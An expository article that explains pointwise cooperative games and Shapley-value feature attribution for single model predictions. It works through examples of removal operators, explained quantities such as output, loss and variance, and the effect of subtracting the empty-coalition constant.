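# Pointwise cooperative games: explaining one prediction as a game played by its input features

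## Cooperative games and the problem of explaining one prediction

A pointwise cooperative game is a tool for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It treats the model's input variables, called features, as players that produce the output together, and records how much of the output each group of features produces without the others. A rule from game theory then turns these amounts into one score per feature. The popular explanation method SHAP is based on such a game. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) named the construction in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, but researchers had already been building such games for about fifteen years.

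Suppose a lender's model scores applicants using their income, debts and repayment history, and an applicant asks how much each feature contributed to their score. This is easy to calculate if the model is linear. As the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Most models that people want explained are not linear, so they have no single weight for each feature.

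### Why changing one feature at a time fails

The most obvious way to explain a prediction is to change one feature, hold the others fixed and see how the output changes. Suppose a model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so there is one unit of output to divide between the features.

At (1, 1), setting $x_1$ to 0 drops the output to 0, so $x_1$ seems responsible for the whole unit. Setting only $x_2$ to 0 has the same effect, so $x_2$ seems responsible for the whole unit too, and the credits add up to 2 instead of 1. At (0, 0), raising either feature alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so neither feature gets any credit. Rescaling can't fix this, since no factor turns two zeros into a total of 1. The output is 1 only when both features are 1, and a procedure that changes one feature at a time can't capture that.

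With redundant features, the error is in the opposite direction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, imagine asking somebody who knows Boolean logic for the value of "1 OR 1". The answer is 1, and it is still 1 if we hide only the first value or only the second, so we would have to conclude that neither value matters, which is plainly wrong. They were criticizing two general explanation methods from 2008, which both scored a feature by the average change in the prediction when that feature alone varied. They instead looked at every subset of the features. This takes a lot of computation, because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, but game theorists were already familiar with lists that give each subset a number.

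### Players, coalitions and worth

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can make binding agreements, and one of its main questions is how to divide what they earn together. A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that gives every subset of $N$ a real number. Any subset $S$ is a coalition, the full set $N$ is the grand coalition, and $v(S)$ is the worth of $S$. The definition has one further condition, $v(\emptyset) = 0$: a group of nobody earns nothing. (A model with all its features removed usually still outputs some number, so getting a game out of a model takes a subtraction.)

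The function $v$ defines the whole game, which has no moves, turns or strategies. Since the worth of the empty coalition is fixed, $2^n - 1$ numbers specify the game. A coalition's worth can be negative, and a larger coalition can be worth less than a smaller one. Both happen often when the players are features, because a feature can lower a prediction.

Gevaert and Saeys use a three-player game to show why dividing the proceeds takes some thought. Alone, the players earn 1, 2 and 4. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, players 2 and 3 earn 7, and all three earn 8. A naive method scores each player by the average worth of the coalitions that include them, which gives 4.25, 5 and 6. These scores total 15.25, but there are only 8 units to divide.

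A subtler problem is that a player's average can rise when only another player has improved. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to any coalition it joins. If player 2 becomes more productive, so that every coalition containing player 2 earns 3 more, player 1 still adds exactly 1 everywhere, but its average rises from 4.25 to 5.75.

The quantity that exposes this is the marginal contribution, the change in worth when player $i$ joins a coalition $S$ that does not yet contain it:

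$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A null player is a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. In a model's game, this is a feature whose presence makes no difference, whichever other features are present. Player 1 in the example is a "dummy" in the strict sense, because its contribution is constant but not zero. Many papers use "dummy" for both cases, so the dummy axiom in one paper is often the null player axiom in another.

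### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a score that uses marginal contributions and nothing else. Imagine the players entering an empty room one at a time in random order, each collecting the change in worth that its entry causes. The Shapley value of a player is the average of what it collects over all $n!$ orders:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

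Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Many orders put the same set $S$ ahead of player $i$. The members of $S$ can line up in $|S|!$ ways, and the players behind $i$ in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways. Collecting those orders gives a second formula with the same result, a sum over coalitions:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

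The factorials give each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ the same total weight, $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size.

In a worked example, the loan applicant has just two features, income and repayment history. Income alone is worth 10 points, history alone 20, and the two together 50. The features can be added in two orders, with either income or history first.

| Order of entry | Income collects | History collects |
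|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 10 − 0 = 10 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| History, then income | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The formula over coalitions gives the same figures, since with two players every weight is 1/2. For income that is ½ · 10 + ½ · 30 = 20. The scores add up to 50. Separately, the features contribute a total of 30 points, and having both adds another 20, a surplus that game theorists call a dividend. Each feature's score is what it contributes alone plus half of that surplus.

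In the three-player game, the Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8. Player 1 gets the 1 unit it always adds, no matter how productive player 2 becomes.

The scores for "1 OR 1" are sensible too. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat a hidden value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values hidden, the result is 1 in three cases out of four, so the expected answer is 3/4. Knowing at least one value raises it to 1, so every non-empty coalition is worth 1/4. Whichever feature enters first gets the full 1/4 and the second gets 0, so each averages 1/8. Both scores are now nonzero, and they sum to the 1/4 difference between the prediction and the expected answer.

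### Four axioms and why they leave one answer

Averaging over orders is an appealing story, but one could tell others. What sets the Shapley value apart is a theorem. It is the only rule for scoring players that satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
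- Null player: a null player scores 0.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's score in it is the same weighted sum of that player's scores in the two.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry records. His efficiency axiom requires the members of a coalition $T$ to share exactly $v(T)$ whenever players outside $T$ never affect any coalition's worth. Null players then get zero without a separate axiom.

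The Shapley value satisfies efficiency. In any single order, the amounts the players collect are the successive changes in value from $v(\emptyset) = 0$ to $v(N)$, so they sum to $v(N)$, and averaging over orders preserves this sum.

The proof that no other rule works uses unanimity games, which are also useful later. For a non-empty coalition $R$, the unanimity game assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all members of $R$, and 0 to every other coalition. The multiplication example is the unanimity game for the pair of features, because with 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, $x_1 \cdot x_2$ equals 1 only when both are present.

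Gevaert and Saeys, adapting a proof that Dubey published in 1975, first derive the scores in a unanimity game. Players outside $R$ are null players and score 0. By efficiency, the scores of the players in $R$ must sum to 1. Any two members of $R$ are symmetric, since the game's value is 0 if either is absent, so they must score the same. Each member of $R$ therefore scores $1/|R|$. In the multiplication example, each feature scores 1/2, whereas changing one feature at a time gave either 1 each or 0 each.

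The second step extends the result to all games. There are $2^n - 1$ unanimity games, one per non-empty coalition, and they are linearly independent. Since $2^n - 1$ numbers describe any game, every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. Linearity then fixes the scores in every game. In the OR example, the unanimity games for feature 1 and feature 2 each have weight ¼, and the one for the pair has weight −¼. So feature 1 gets ¼ · (1 − ½) = 1/8, as before.

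The theorem's value for explaining models is a separate question. In economics, the axioms express what players could fairly claim, and much of the surrounding theory concerns which groups would leave if they disliked the division. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) concede in *Explaining by Removing* that machine learning has no counterpart to a player refusing to take part. A feature such as income can't object to its share, so the axioms have to be justified as bookkeeping rules, and some are easier to justify than others. Efficiency means the explanation accounts for the full amount. The null player axiom gives no credit to features that do nothing. Linearity is harder to motivate in the abstract, but it has at least one practical use. A random forest predicts by averaging many decision trees, and linearity makes it possible to score the features tree by tree and average the results.

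### One prediction or a whole dataset

Covert and colleagues distinguish global interpretability, which covers a model's behaviour across a dataset, from local interpretability, which covers individual predictions such as one patient's diagnosis. How important income is to a model is a global question, while how much income contributed to one applicant's score is a local one. Both kinds of work can use cooperative games with the same features as players, but they define a coalition's worth differently. In a global game, the worth might be how much the coalition's features reduce the model's error over all the data, while in a pointwise game it concerns only the model's output at one input.

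The multiplication example shows how much the answers can differ. At (1, 1), compared with (0, 0), the first feature scores 1/2. At (1, 0), the first feature has the same value, but the second is 0 whether it is present or not, so every coalition is worth 0 and the first feature scores 0. A pointwise score therefore belongs to a feature at a particular input, since no single number for $x_1$ would be right at both points.

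This dependence on the input also makes the problem manageable. Complex models have no single set of coefficients that describes all their predictions, as linear models do. But *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out that even in a complex model, the relationships become easier to describe when one concentrates on a single prediction.

The chapter *Shapley Values* uses the example of a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for a certain flat, against an average prediction of €310,000, and the task is to explain the difference of −€10,000. In the chapter's illustrative answer, a nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area of 50 square metres €10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. The −€50,000 is the ban's contribution to this prediction, given the flat's other features, and not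 an estimate of how cat bans affect prices in general.

### From Shapley to pointwise games

Shapley's paper *A value for n-person games* (1953, online reprint 2009) addresses a gap in game theory, not the problem of explaining predictions. The theory assumes that players can evaluate any prospect that might arise. Having to play a game is one such prospect, so players should be able to say what a game is worth to them before they enter it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" and applied it to simple models of ownership, production and exchange. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it became a central concept in the field, with political as well as economic uses.

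By 2001, statisticians had used the Shapley value in regression to divide up a model's performance over a dataset. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with the idea of applying it to single predictions. A 2009 version of their method retrained the classifier for every subset of features. In their 2010 paper, they instead averaged over the possible values of the hidden features and proved that the resulting scores are the Shapley values of a cooperative game. They estimated these scores by sampling orderings of the features, which avoids going through all $2^n$ subsets.

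Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They noticed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, and showed that only the Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable for explanations of that form. In SHAP, the base value is the expected output when none of the features are known.

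Covert and colleagues examined a wider set of 26 methods. They showed that each method combines a way of removing features, a choice of model behaviour to examine, and a way of summarising the results, and that each has an underlying cooperative game, although few of the methods' inventors had game theory in mind. They allowed the empty coalition to have a nonzero worth, so their efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up to the worth of the grand coalition minus that of the empty one.

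Gevaert and Saeys adopted the three choices, crediting their source, and returned to the stricter definition in which $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Their contribution was to connect these games with additive decompositions, which write a model as a sum of functions that each depend on one group of features. They proved that any attribution method based on removing features amounts to scoring the players, or groups of players, in a pointwise cooperative game, possibly after shifting every coalition's worth by the same constant.

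## Building the game at one input

Two of the three choices that Covert and colleagues identified, how to remove features and which quantity to explain, define the game by setting the worth of every coalition. The third choice is how to summarize those worths as scores, and the Shapley value is only one option. Any way of removing features can be combined with any quantity and any summary. Covert and colleagues produced and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing these choices.

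Two older methods show how much a feature's score depends on how the game is defined. Occlusion replaces one feature of an input with a fixed value and records how the model's output changes. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes one column of the training data, trains a new model and records how its performance changes. Both methods summarize a feature's influence by the effect of removing it alone. But Gevaert and Saeys point out that a feature can move the output a lot while barely affecting performance. Such a feature scores high under occlusion and low under LOCO. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, that the rule giving each coalition its worth is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

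### The definition, step by step

Gevaert and Saeys define the pointwise cooperative game in their Definition 40. It needs a model $f$, an input $x$, a removal operator and an explained quantity. The worth of a coalition $S$ then takes four steps:

1. Remove the features outside $S$ from the model. This gives a new function that depends only on the features in $S$.
2. Work out the explained quantity for this new function and read off its value at $x$. This is the unshifted worth, $u(S)$.
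3. Do the same with every feature removed. This is the constant, $c = u(\emptyset)$.
4. Subtract: $v(S) = u(S) - c$.

In symbols, if $P_T$ is the operator that removes the features in $T$, and $\Phi$ is the explained quantity,

$$v(S) = \Phi\big(P_{N \setminus S}(f)\big)(x) - \Phi\big(P_N(f)\big)(x).$$

In the simplest case, $\Phi$ leaves the function unchanged, and the worth is the output of the reduced model at $x$. The subtraction gives the empty coalition a worth of zero, as the definition of a cooperative game requires.

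The operator $P_T$ acts on the model rather than the input and returns another function. Gevaert and Saeys impose two conditions on $P_T$.

- The function $P_T(f)$ must not depend on the features in $T$. Changing their values must leave its output the same.
- Removing nothing must change nothing, so $P_\emptyset(f) = f$.

Replacing the removed features with their values in a fixed baseline $b$ meets both conditions. The reduced model does not depend on the removed features' original values, and it equals the original model when no features are removed.

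Some common practices fail the first condition. Covert and colleagues give the example of methods that "remove" part of an image by blurring it. A mountain is still recognisable after blurring, so the output still depends on pixels that were supposed to be gone. The second condition ensures that $u(N)$, the total that the scores divide up, is the explained quantity for the actual model at the actual input.

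The conditions require little else. An operator that returned the constant function 0 whenever any feature was missing would satisfy both of them. In a game that explains the output, every coalition short of the full set would have value 0, and the game would not show how the features work together. A removal operator therefore needs some justification beyond being valid.

### A worked example

Take the model

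$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2 + x_2 x_3$$

at the input $x = (3, 4, 5)$, with the output as the explained quantity and $(1, 1, 1)$ as the baseline. To find the worth of the coalition $\{2, 3\}$, keep $x_2 = 4$ and $x_3 = 5$ and set $x_1$ to 1. The output is $1 + 4 + 20 = 25$. With all three features set to 1, the output is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The coalition is therefore worth $25 - 3 = 22$. The other coalitions work the same way:

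| Features present | Point where the model runs | $u(S)$ | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 1, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 5) | 7 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, 4, 1) | 11 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | (3, 1, 5) | 9 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 4, 5) | 25 | 22 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (3, 4, 5) | 27 | 24 |

Feature 1 adds 2 to every coalition it joins, because no term in the formula combines $x_1$ with another feature. Features 2 and 3 are worth 6 and 4 separately but 22 together. The extra 12 comes from the product $x_2 x_3$.

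Gevaert and Saeys work through the same function and input with a baseline of (0, 0, 0). The function's output at that baseline is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing and $u$ and $v$ are identical. Their game also differs from this one by more than a constant. In their game, feature 3 alone is worth 0, because setting the absent $x_2$ to 0 makes the product 0. Here it is worth 4, because the absent $x_2$ is set to 1 and so multiplies $x_3$ by 1.

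### A new input means a new game

The construction is "pointwise" because it assigns a separate game to each pair of a model and an input. Suppose $x_2$ falls from 4 to 2 while the other features stay the same, giving the input (3, 2, 5). The model's output for the coalition $\{2, 3\}$ is now $1 + 2 + 10 = 13$, so the coalition's worth falls from 22 to $13 - 3 = 10$.

Coalitions without feature 2 keep their old worths because they replace $x_2$ with 1. The constant also stays at 3. When the output is the explained quantity, the constant is the same at every input for any valid removal operator, because the first condition ensures that the function left after removing every feature depends on none of them.

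Each game uses very little of the model. In the example, the game depends only on the model's output at eight points, the corners of a box between the baseline and the input. Any other model that matches $f$ at those corners has the same game at (3, 4, 5), however differently it behaves elsewhere, even inside the box. An explanation computed from this game is therefore the same for both models.

Van Batenburg's mathematics thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), shows that every cooperative game is the pointwise game of some model. Van Batenburg builds the same game from a model at one input, defining each coalition's worth as the model's output for that coalition minus its output for the empty coalition. He then reverses the construction by defining, for any cooperative game, a model that outputs the required worth at each of the $2^n$ inputs corresponding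 to a coalition and 0 everywhere else. Building a game from a model this way imposes no special structure, so any that pointwise games have in practice comes from the kinds of models people train.

The reversal works only if different coalitions lead to different inputs. With a baseline, this fails when a feature's actual value equals its baseline value, because keeping or removing the feature then gives the same input. The feature becomes a null player in that game, even if the model relies on it heavily at other inputs.

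A player can also be a group of input variables. In one example, van Batenburg cuts a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels into four square regions. Each region is a player, and removing a region turns it black. This game has 16 coalitions, but it would have $2^{65{,}536}$ if every pixel were a player. Grouping makes the game small enough to compute, but the regions' scores give no information about individual pixels.

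### What the worth can measure

So far, the worth has been the model's output. Covert and colleagues observe that removing features can explain almost any function, including the activity of a hidden layer in a neural network. The most common alternatives to the output are measures of error.

A coalition's worth can be defined as minus the loss against the true label. The loss grows as the prediction gets further from the correct answer, so features that improve the prediction raise the worth. LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, uses this quantity. The loss can also be measured against the model's own output with all features present, which requires no label. Coalitions that reproduce this original prediction by themselves then have a high worth, whether or not the prediction was right.

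These quantities can give the same feature very different roles. Suppose the correct answer at (3, 4, 5) is 20, while the model predicts 27, and measure the loss by squared error. The unshifted worths of four coalitions are:

| Features present | Output | Minus squared error against the label, 20 | Minus squared error against the full output, 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −289 | −576 |
| 1 | 5 | −225 | −484 |
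| 2 and 3 | 25 | −25 | −4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 27 | −49 | 0 |

Feature 1 contributes different amounts in the three games, although the model is the same. In the output game, it always adds 2. In the label game, it adds 64 when it joins the empty coalition, because moving the prediction from 3 to 5 brings it closer to the label, 20. When it joins features 2 and 3, it subtracts 24, because the prediction is already too high and feature 1 raises it further. In the game on the model's own output, it adds 92 in the first case and 4 in the second.

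The output game shows which features raised or lowered the prediction, while the label game shows which features made it more or less accurate. A lender can't use the label game when an applicant asks for an explanation, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. It is more useful once the outcome is known, for finding which features contributed to the model's errors on loans that weren't repaid.

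When the game uses a loss, the constant also depends on the case. With every feature removed, the model in the example outputs 3 at every input, but the error of that output depends on the label. The constant is −289 for a label of 20 and −49 for a label of 10.

Covert and colleagues also describe a quantity between these two, which is used by INVASE, a method that selects influential features. It is the average loss over the labels possible for the given input, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids judging a reasonable prediction by one unlikely outcome, but it requires estimating those probabilities.

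### Models with several outputs

A worth is a single number, so when a model has several outputs, we must choose how to get one number from them. A classifier for cats, dogs and foxes produces one score per class, and people usually explain the class of interest. Sarpong and Commey take the worth from the logit of that class, which is its raw score before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

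A feature can change a class's logit without changing its probability, because softmax, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. If a feature adds 2 to the scores of cat, dog and fox alike, it adds 2 to the worth in the game on the cat logit but leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged. The game on the logit would therefore mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose "cat".

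One could also try to explain all the outputs at once, by making a coalition's worth a list of numbers, one per output. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that if the Shapley axioms apply to whole lists, the only rule that satisfies them computes ordinary Shapley values for each output separately. Under these axioms, a feature's score on one output cannot take account of its effect on another, even when the outputs are related, as in the biomedical models the paper studies, some of which estimate the ages of several organs, such as the brain, heart and liver, from the same data.

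The argument with unanimity games from the previous section shows why. If a coalition $R$ produces the list $a$ when all its members are present and nothing otherwise, each member gets $a/|R|$. Each entry of the list is split equally among the members, so credit cannot move from one position to another. Linearity extends this to all games. A method that mixes the outputs must therefore give up at least one axiom. The separate games can still share computation, since running the model once at each reduced input gives all the outputs.

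A language model has a very large number of outputs, one probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To explain an answer, one can treat the words of the prompt as players and fix the answer in advance. If the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the worth of a coalition is the probability of "Paris" when the prompt contains only the coalition's words, with a placeholder in place of the others. If the answer weren't fixed, coalitions could be scored on different answers, because the model might write something else once "France" is missing.

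The choice of scale matters for longer answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer's log probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the tokens. Scores computed on the probability scale don't add up across tokens this way.

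Prompts also differ in length, whereas Gevaert and Saeys assume a fixed number of features. They encounter the same problem when the explanation method LIME divides images into segments, because the number of segments varies between images. Their guarantee that LIME fits the framework therefore covers tabular data but not images. The game is still well defined for a single prompt, but a new prompt can change the players as well as the worths.

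### How the scale creates interactions

Whether two features interact can depend on the units used to measure the worth. For example, we can explain the prediction of a classifier with log-odds $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (1, 1), using the baseline (0, 0). The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which range from minus infinity to plus infinity and equal 0 when $p = 1/2$.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
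|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.881 |

In log-odds, each feature is worth 3 alone and the pair is worth 6, so the interaction is $6 - 3 - 3 = 0$. In probability, each feature is worth about 0.251 alone and the pair about 0.863, so the interaction is about 0.36, which is more than either feature is worth alone.

The interaction comes from the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Starting from −4, adding the first feature moves the log-odds along a mostly flat stretch, and adding the second moves them across the steep part. If the formula began with −1 instead and kept the same feature weights, the first feature would move the log-odds across the steep part and the second would move them along the part where the curve flattens out. The interaction in probability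 would then be about −0.50, so even the sign of an interaction can depend on the starting log-odds.

Transforming the model's output can also remove an interaction. The product $x_2 x_3$ in the running example creates an interaction of 12 between features 2 and 3. If the model were this product alone, taking the logarithm of its output would remove the interaction, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

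An applicant who wants to know how their debts affected their chance of approval is asking about probability, so the interaction on that scale is part of the answer. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier has learned to combine two features would do better with log-odds, because an interaction on that scale can't come from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability.

When removal averages over several possible values instead of using one baseline, the order of averaging and applying the explained quantity matters. Definition 40 removes the features first and then applies the explained quantity. Suppose a missing feature has two equally likely values, which give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Under Definition 40, the probabilities average to 0.7, and the log-odds of 0.7 are about 0.85. Treating the log-odds as the model's output instead means averaging 0 and 2.20,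 which gives 1.10. Both procedures could reasonably be called "explaining the log-odds", but they produce different games, so anyone reporting the scores should specify which one they used. The two procedures agree when there is a single baseline, because there is nothing to average.

### Games about a whole dataset

Definition 40 also allows explained quantities that have the same value at every input. Gevaert and Saeys call these global, and their two main examples are the average loss over a dataset and the variance of the model's output. The resulting game does not depend on $x$, so the whole model has a single game, which they still call pointwise.

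Covert and colleagues note that the global game for the average loss is the average, over the dataset, of the local games on the loss against the true label. Shapley values are linear, so they average in the same way. The scores from SAGE, a method for measuring how much each feature helps a model's performance, are therefore the averages of the LossSHAP scores for individual predictions.

Averaging the output games would not produce a useful measure of importance. In a linear model, if a feature's contributions are measured from its average value, the positive and negative ones cancel and average to zero over the dataset, however heavily the model relies on the feature. A loss game avoids this because a feature can make predictions more accurate both when it raises them and when it lowers them.

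Variance also avoids the cancellation if the worth of a coalition is defined as the variance of the output across the data when the model has only the coalition's features. If the model is $x_1 + x_2$, and the features are independent with variances of 1 and 4, they are worth 1 and 4 alone and 5 together. The constant is zero because a model with no features gives the same output everywhere.

Two quantities that look different can also lead to the same game. Gevaert and Saeys list Shapley Effects, a method for finding which features drive a model's output, as a game on variance. Covert and colleagues list it as a game on the average loss against the model's own full output. Both are correct if the loss is squared error and the reduced model predicts the average output given the features that are present. The output's total variance is then the variance explained by a coalition's features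 plus the remaining squared error, so the negative squared error equals the explained variance minus the total variance. The total variance is the same for every coalition, so subtracting the constant removes it.

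## The constant shift: making the empty coalition worth zero

In the running example, subtracting the constant lowers every coalition's worth by 3, which doesn't change the difference between any two worths. Shapley values depend only on these differences, so they stay the same. But other scoring rules give different answers depending on whether the constant is subtracted, and some give credit to features the model never uses.

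The constant can also be much larger than the effects of interest. In the apartment example, the difference to explain was −€10,000. If removal means averaging over the data, the empty coalition is worth the average prediction, €310,000, before the shift. A rule that includes even a tenth of this constant in a feature's score adds €31,000 that has nothing to do with the feature.

### Where the constant goes

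Štrumbelj and Kononenko define a coalition's worth as the expected prediction given its features minus the expected prediction given no features.

Lundberg and Lee kept the constant and reported it separately. A SHAP explanation has the form

$$g(z) = \varphi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Setting every $z_i$ to 0 leaves only the base value $\varphi_0$, so $\varphi_0 = c$. In the running example the explanation is 27 = 3 + 2 + 12 + 10. The base value belongs to no feature, but readers need it. Without it, the scores 2, 12 and 10 would fit a prediction of 124 that started from 100 just as well.

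Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, adapted the scoring rule instead of shifting the worths. They wanted to score groups of dependent features using games in which the empty coalition is worth the average prediction. They call such games "non-cooperative", meaning only that $u(\emptyset)$ is not zero. The name can mislead, because elsewhere in game theory a non-cooperative game is one whose players choose strategies without binding agreements.

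They also mention adding an extra player to absorb the constant, but don't pursue it. This can be done in more than one way. In one game, player 0 adds 3 to every coalition it joins, and the features keep their shifted worths. Player 0 then has a Shapley value of 3 and the features have 2, 12 and 10, so the SHAP base value becomes an ordinary score. In another game, a coalition $S$ of features is worth $u(S)$ with player 0 and nothing without it. Player 0 then shares in everything the features produce, so its Shapley value is 13 and the features get 1, 7 and 6. Both games give the empty coalition zero and have 27 units to divide, so the definition of a cooperative game doesn't determine which to use.

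### When the constant cancels

Many rules score a feature by a weighted sum of worths, and Gevaert and Saeys limit their framework to rules of this kind. Let $a_i(S)$ be the weight that a rule puts on coalition $S$ when it scores feature $i$. Since $u(S) = v(S) + c$ for every coalition,

$$\sum_{S} a_i(S)\,u(S) = \sum_{S} a_i(S)\,v(S) + c \sum_{S} a_i(S).$$

The last term is the entire effect of the shift on the score. If $c$ is nonzero, it is zero exactly when the weights for feature $i$ sum to zero.

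Any rule built from marginal contributions meets this condition, because each marginal contribution adds one worth and subtracts another with the same weight. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses this to apply such rules directly to unshifted games. For the Shapley value, only the efficiency axiom needs rewording, as Covert and colleagues had already done.

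Here is the calculation for feature 2 in the running example:

| Features present | Weight | Weight × $u(S)$ | Weight × $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1/6 | −5/6 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1/6 | −7/6 | −2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 4/3 |
| 1 and 3 | −1/3 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 25/6 | 11/3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The same calculation gives 2 for feature 1 and 10 for feature 3. Features 2 and 3 each get their value alone (6 and 4, respectively) plus half of the 12 from their product. The three scores add up to 24, which is 27 − 3.

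The constant cancels in the full sum over coalitions but may not cancel in a sample. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues build on a method from Štrumbelj and Kononenko that draws a coalition and a row of data together, then records how the output changes when the feature joins. Each draw is a difference, so a constant added to the model cancels. If a program instead drew single worths and weighted each one separately, the weights in its sample would rarely sum to exactly zero, and the leftover multiple of $c$ would add noise to the estimate. With a constant of €310,000, that noise could hide a €10,000 effect. Subtracting $c$ before sampling removes this source of error.

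### Rules that keep the constant

Gevaert and Saeys describe a simple rule that scores a feature by the model's output when all the other features are removed. The rule puts a weight of 1 on a single coalition, so the weights sum to 1 and each score includes the whole constant. In the running example, the features score 5, 9 and 7 before the shift and 2, 6 and 4 after it.

Suppose the model also has a fourth input that it ignores. With only that input present, the model still outputs 3, so the unshifted rule gives the input a score of 3. After the shift, its score is 0.

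The average worth of the coalitions that contain a feature, the naive score from the three-player game, has the same problem:

| Rule for scoring feature $i$ | Sum of weights | Scores from $u$ | Scores from $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 2, 12, 10 | 2, 12, 10 |
| Output with all features, minus output without $i$ | 0 | 2, 18, 16 | 2, 18, 16 |
| Output with $i$ alone | 1 | 5, 9, 7 | 2, 6, 4 |
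| Average worth of coalitions containing $i$ | 1 | 13, 18, 17 | 10, 15, 14 |

In each of the last two rows, the constant raises all three scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the features. The order alone may be enough for some purposes. Miroshnikov and colleagues mention Regulation B, a US rule that requires lenders to notify applicants they turn down and explain which attributes contributed to the decision. A lender that only wanted to rank the features could ignore the shift.

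The sizes and signs of the scores are less robust. Feature 2 alone scores three times as much as feature 1 after the shift, but less than twice as much before it. If $x_1$ were −1 instead of 3, feature 1 alone would lower the output from 3 to 1. Its shifted score would correctly be negative, at −2, but its unshifted score would be 1, which an applicant would reasonably take to mean the feature had helped.

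Gevaert and Saeys also construct a rule that gives every feature a score of 1, whatever the model and the input, to show that one of their axioms doesn't imply another. The rule fits their definition of an attribution method if removing all the features always leaves a function that outputs 1. It then puts all its weight on the empty coalition. That coalition is worth 0 in the pointwise game, so the game contributes nothing to the scores, which come entirely from the constant.

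### Why overwriting the empty coalition goes wrong

A cooperative game only needs $v(\emptyset) = 0$, so replacing $u(\emptyset)$ with 0 and leaving the other worths unchanged also gives a valid game, $\tilde{u}$. In the running example, however, the Shapley values of $\tilde{u}$ are 3, 13 and 11 instead of 2, 12 and 10.

These scores are easy to mistake for the right ones because they add up to 27, the full prediction. But when the first feature enters, the worth jumps from 0 to a level that already includes the constant, so that feature's score in that order is its own contribution plus 3. Each feature enters first in a third of the orders, so this adds 1 to each average. With $n$ features and a constant $c$, overwriting adds $c/n$ to every Shapley value.

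If the model has a fourth input that it ignores, the overwritten game gives the features 2.75, 12.75, 10.75 and 0.75. The ignored feature gets credit, and adding it to the data changes the other three scores.

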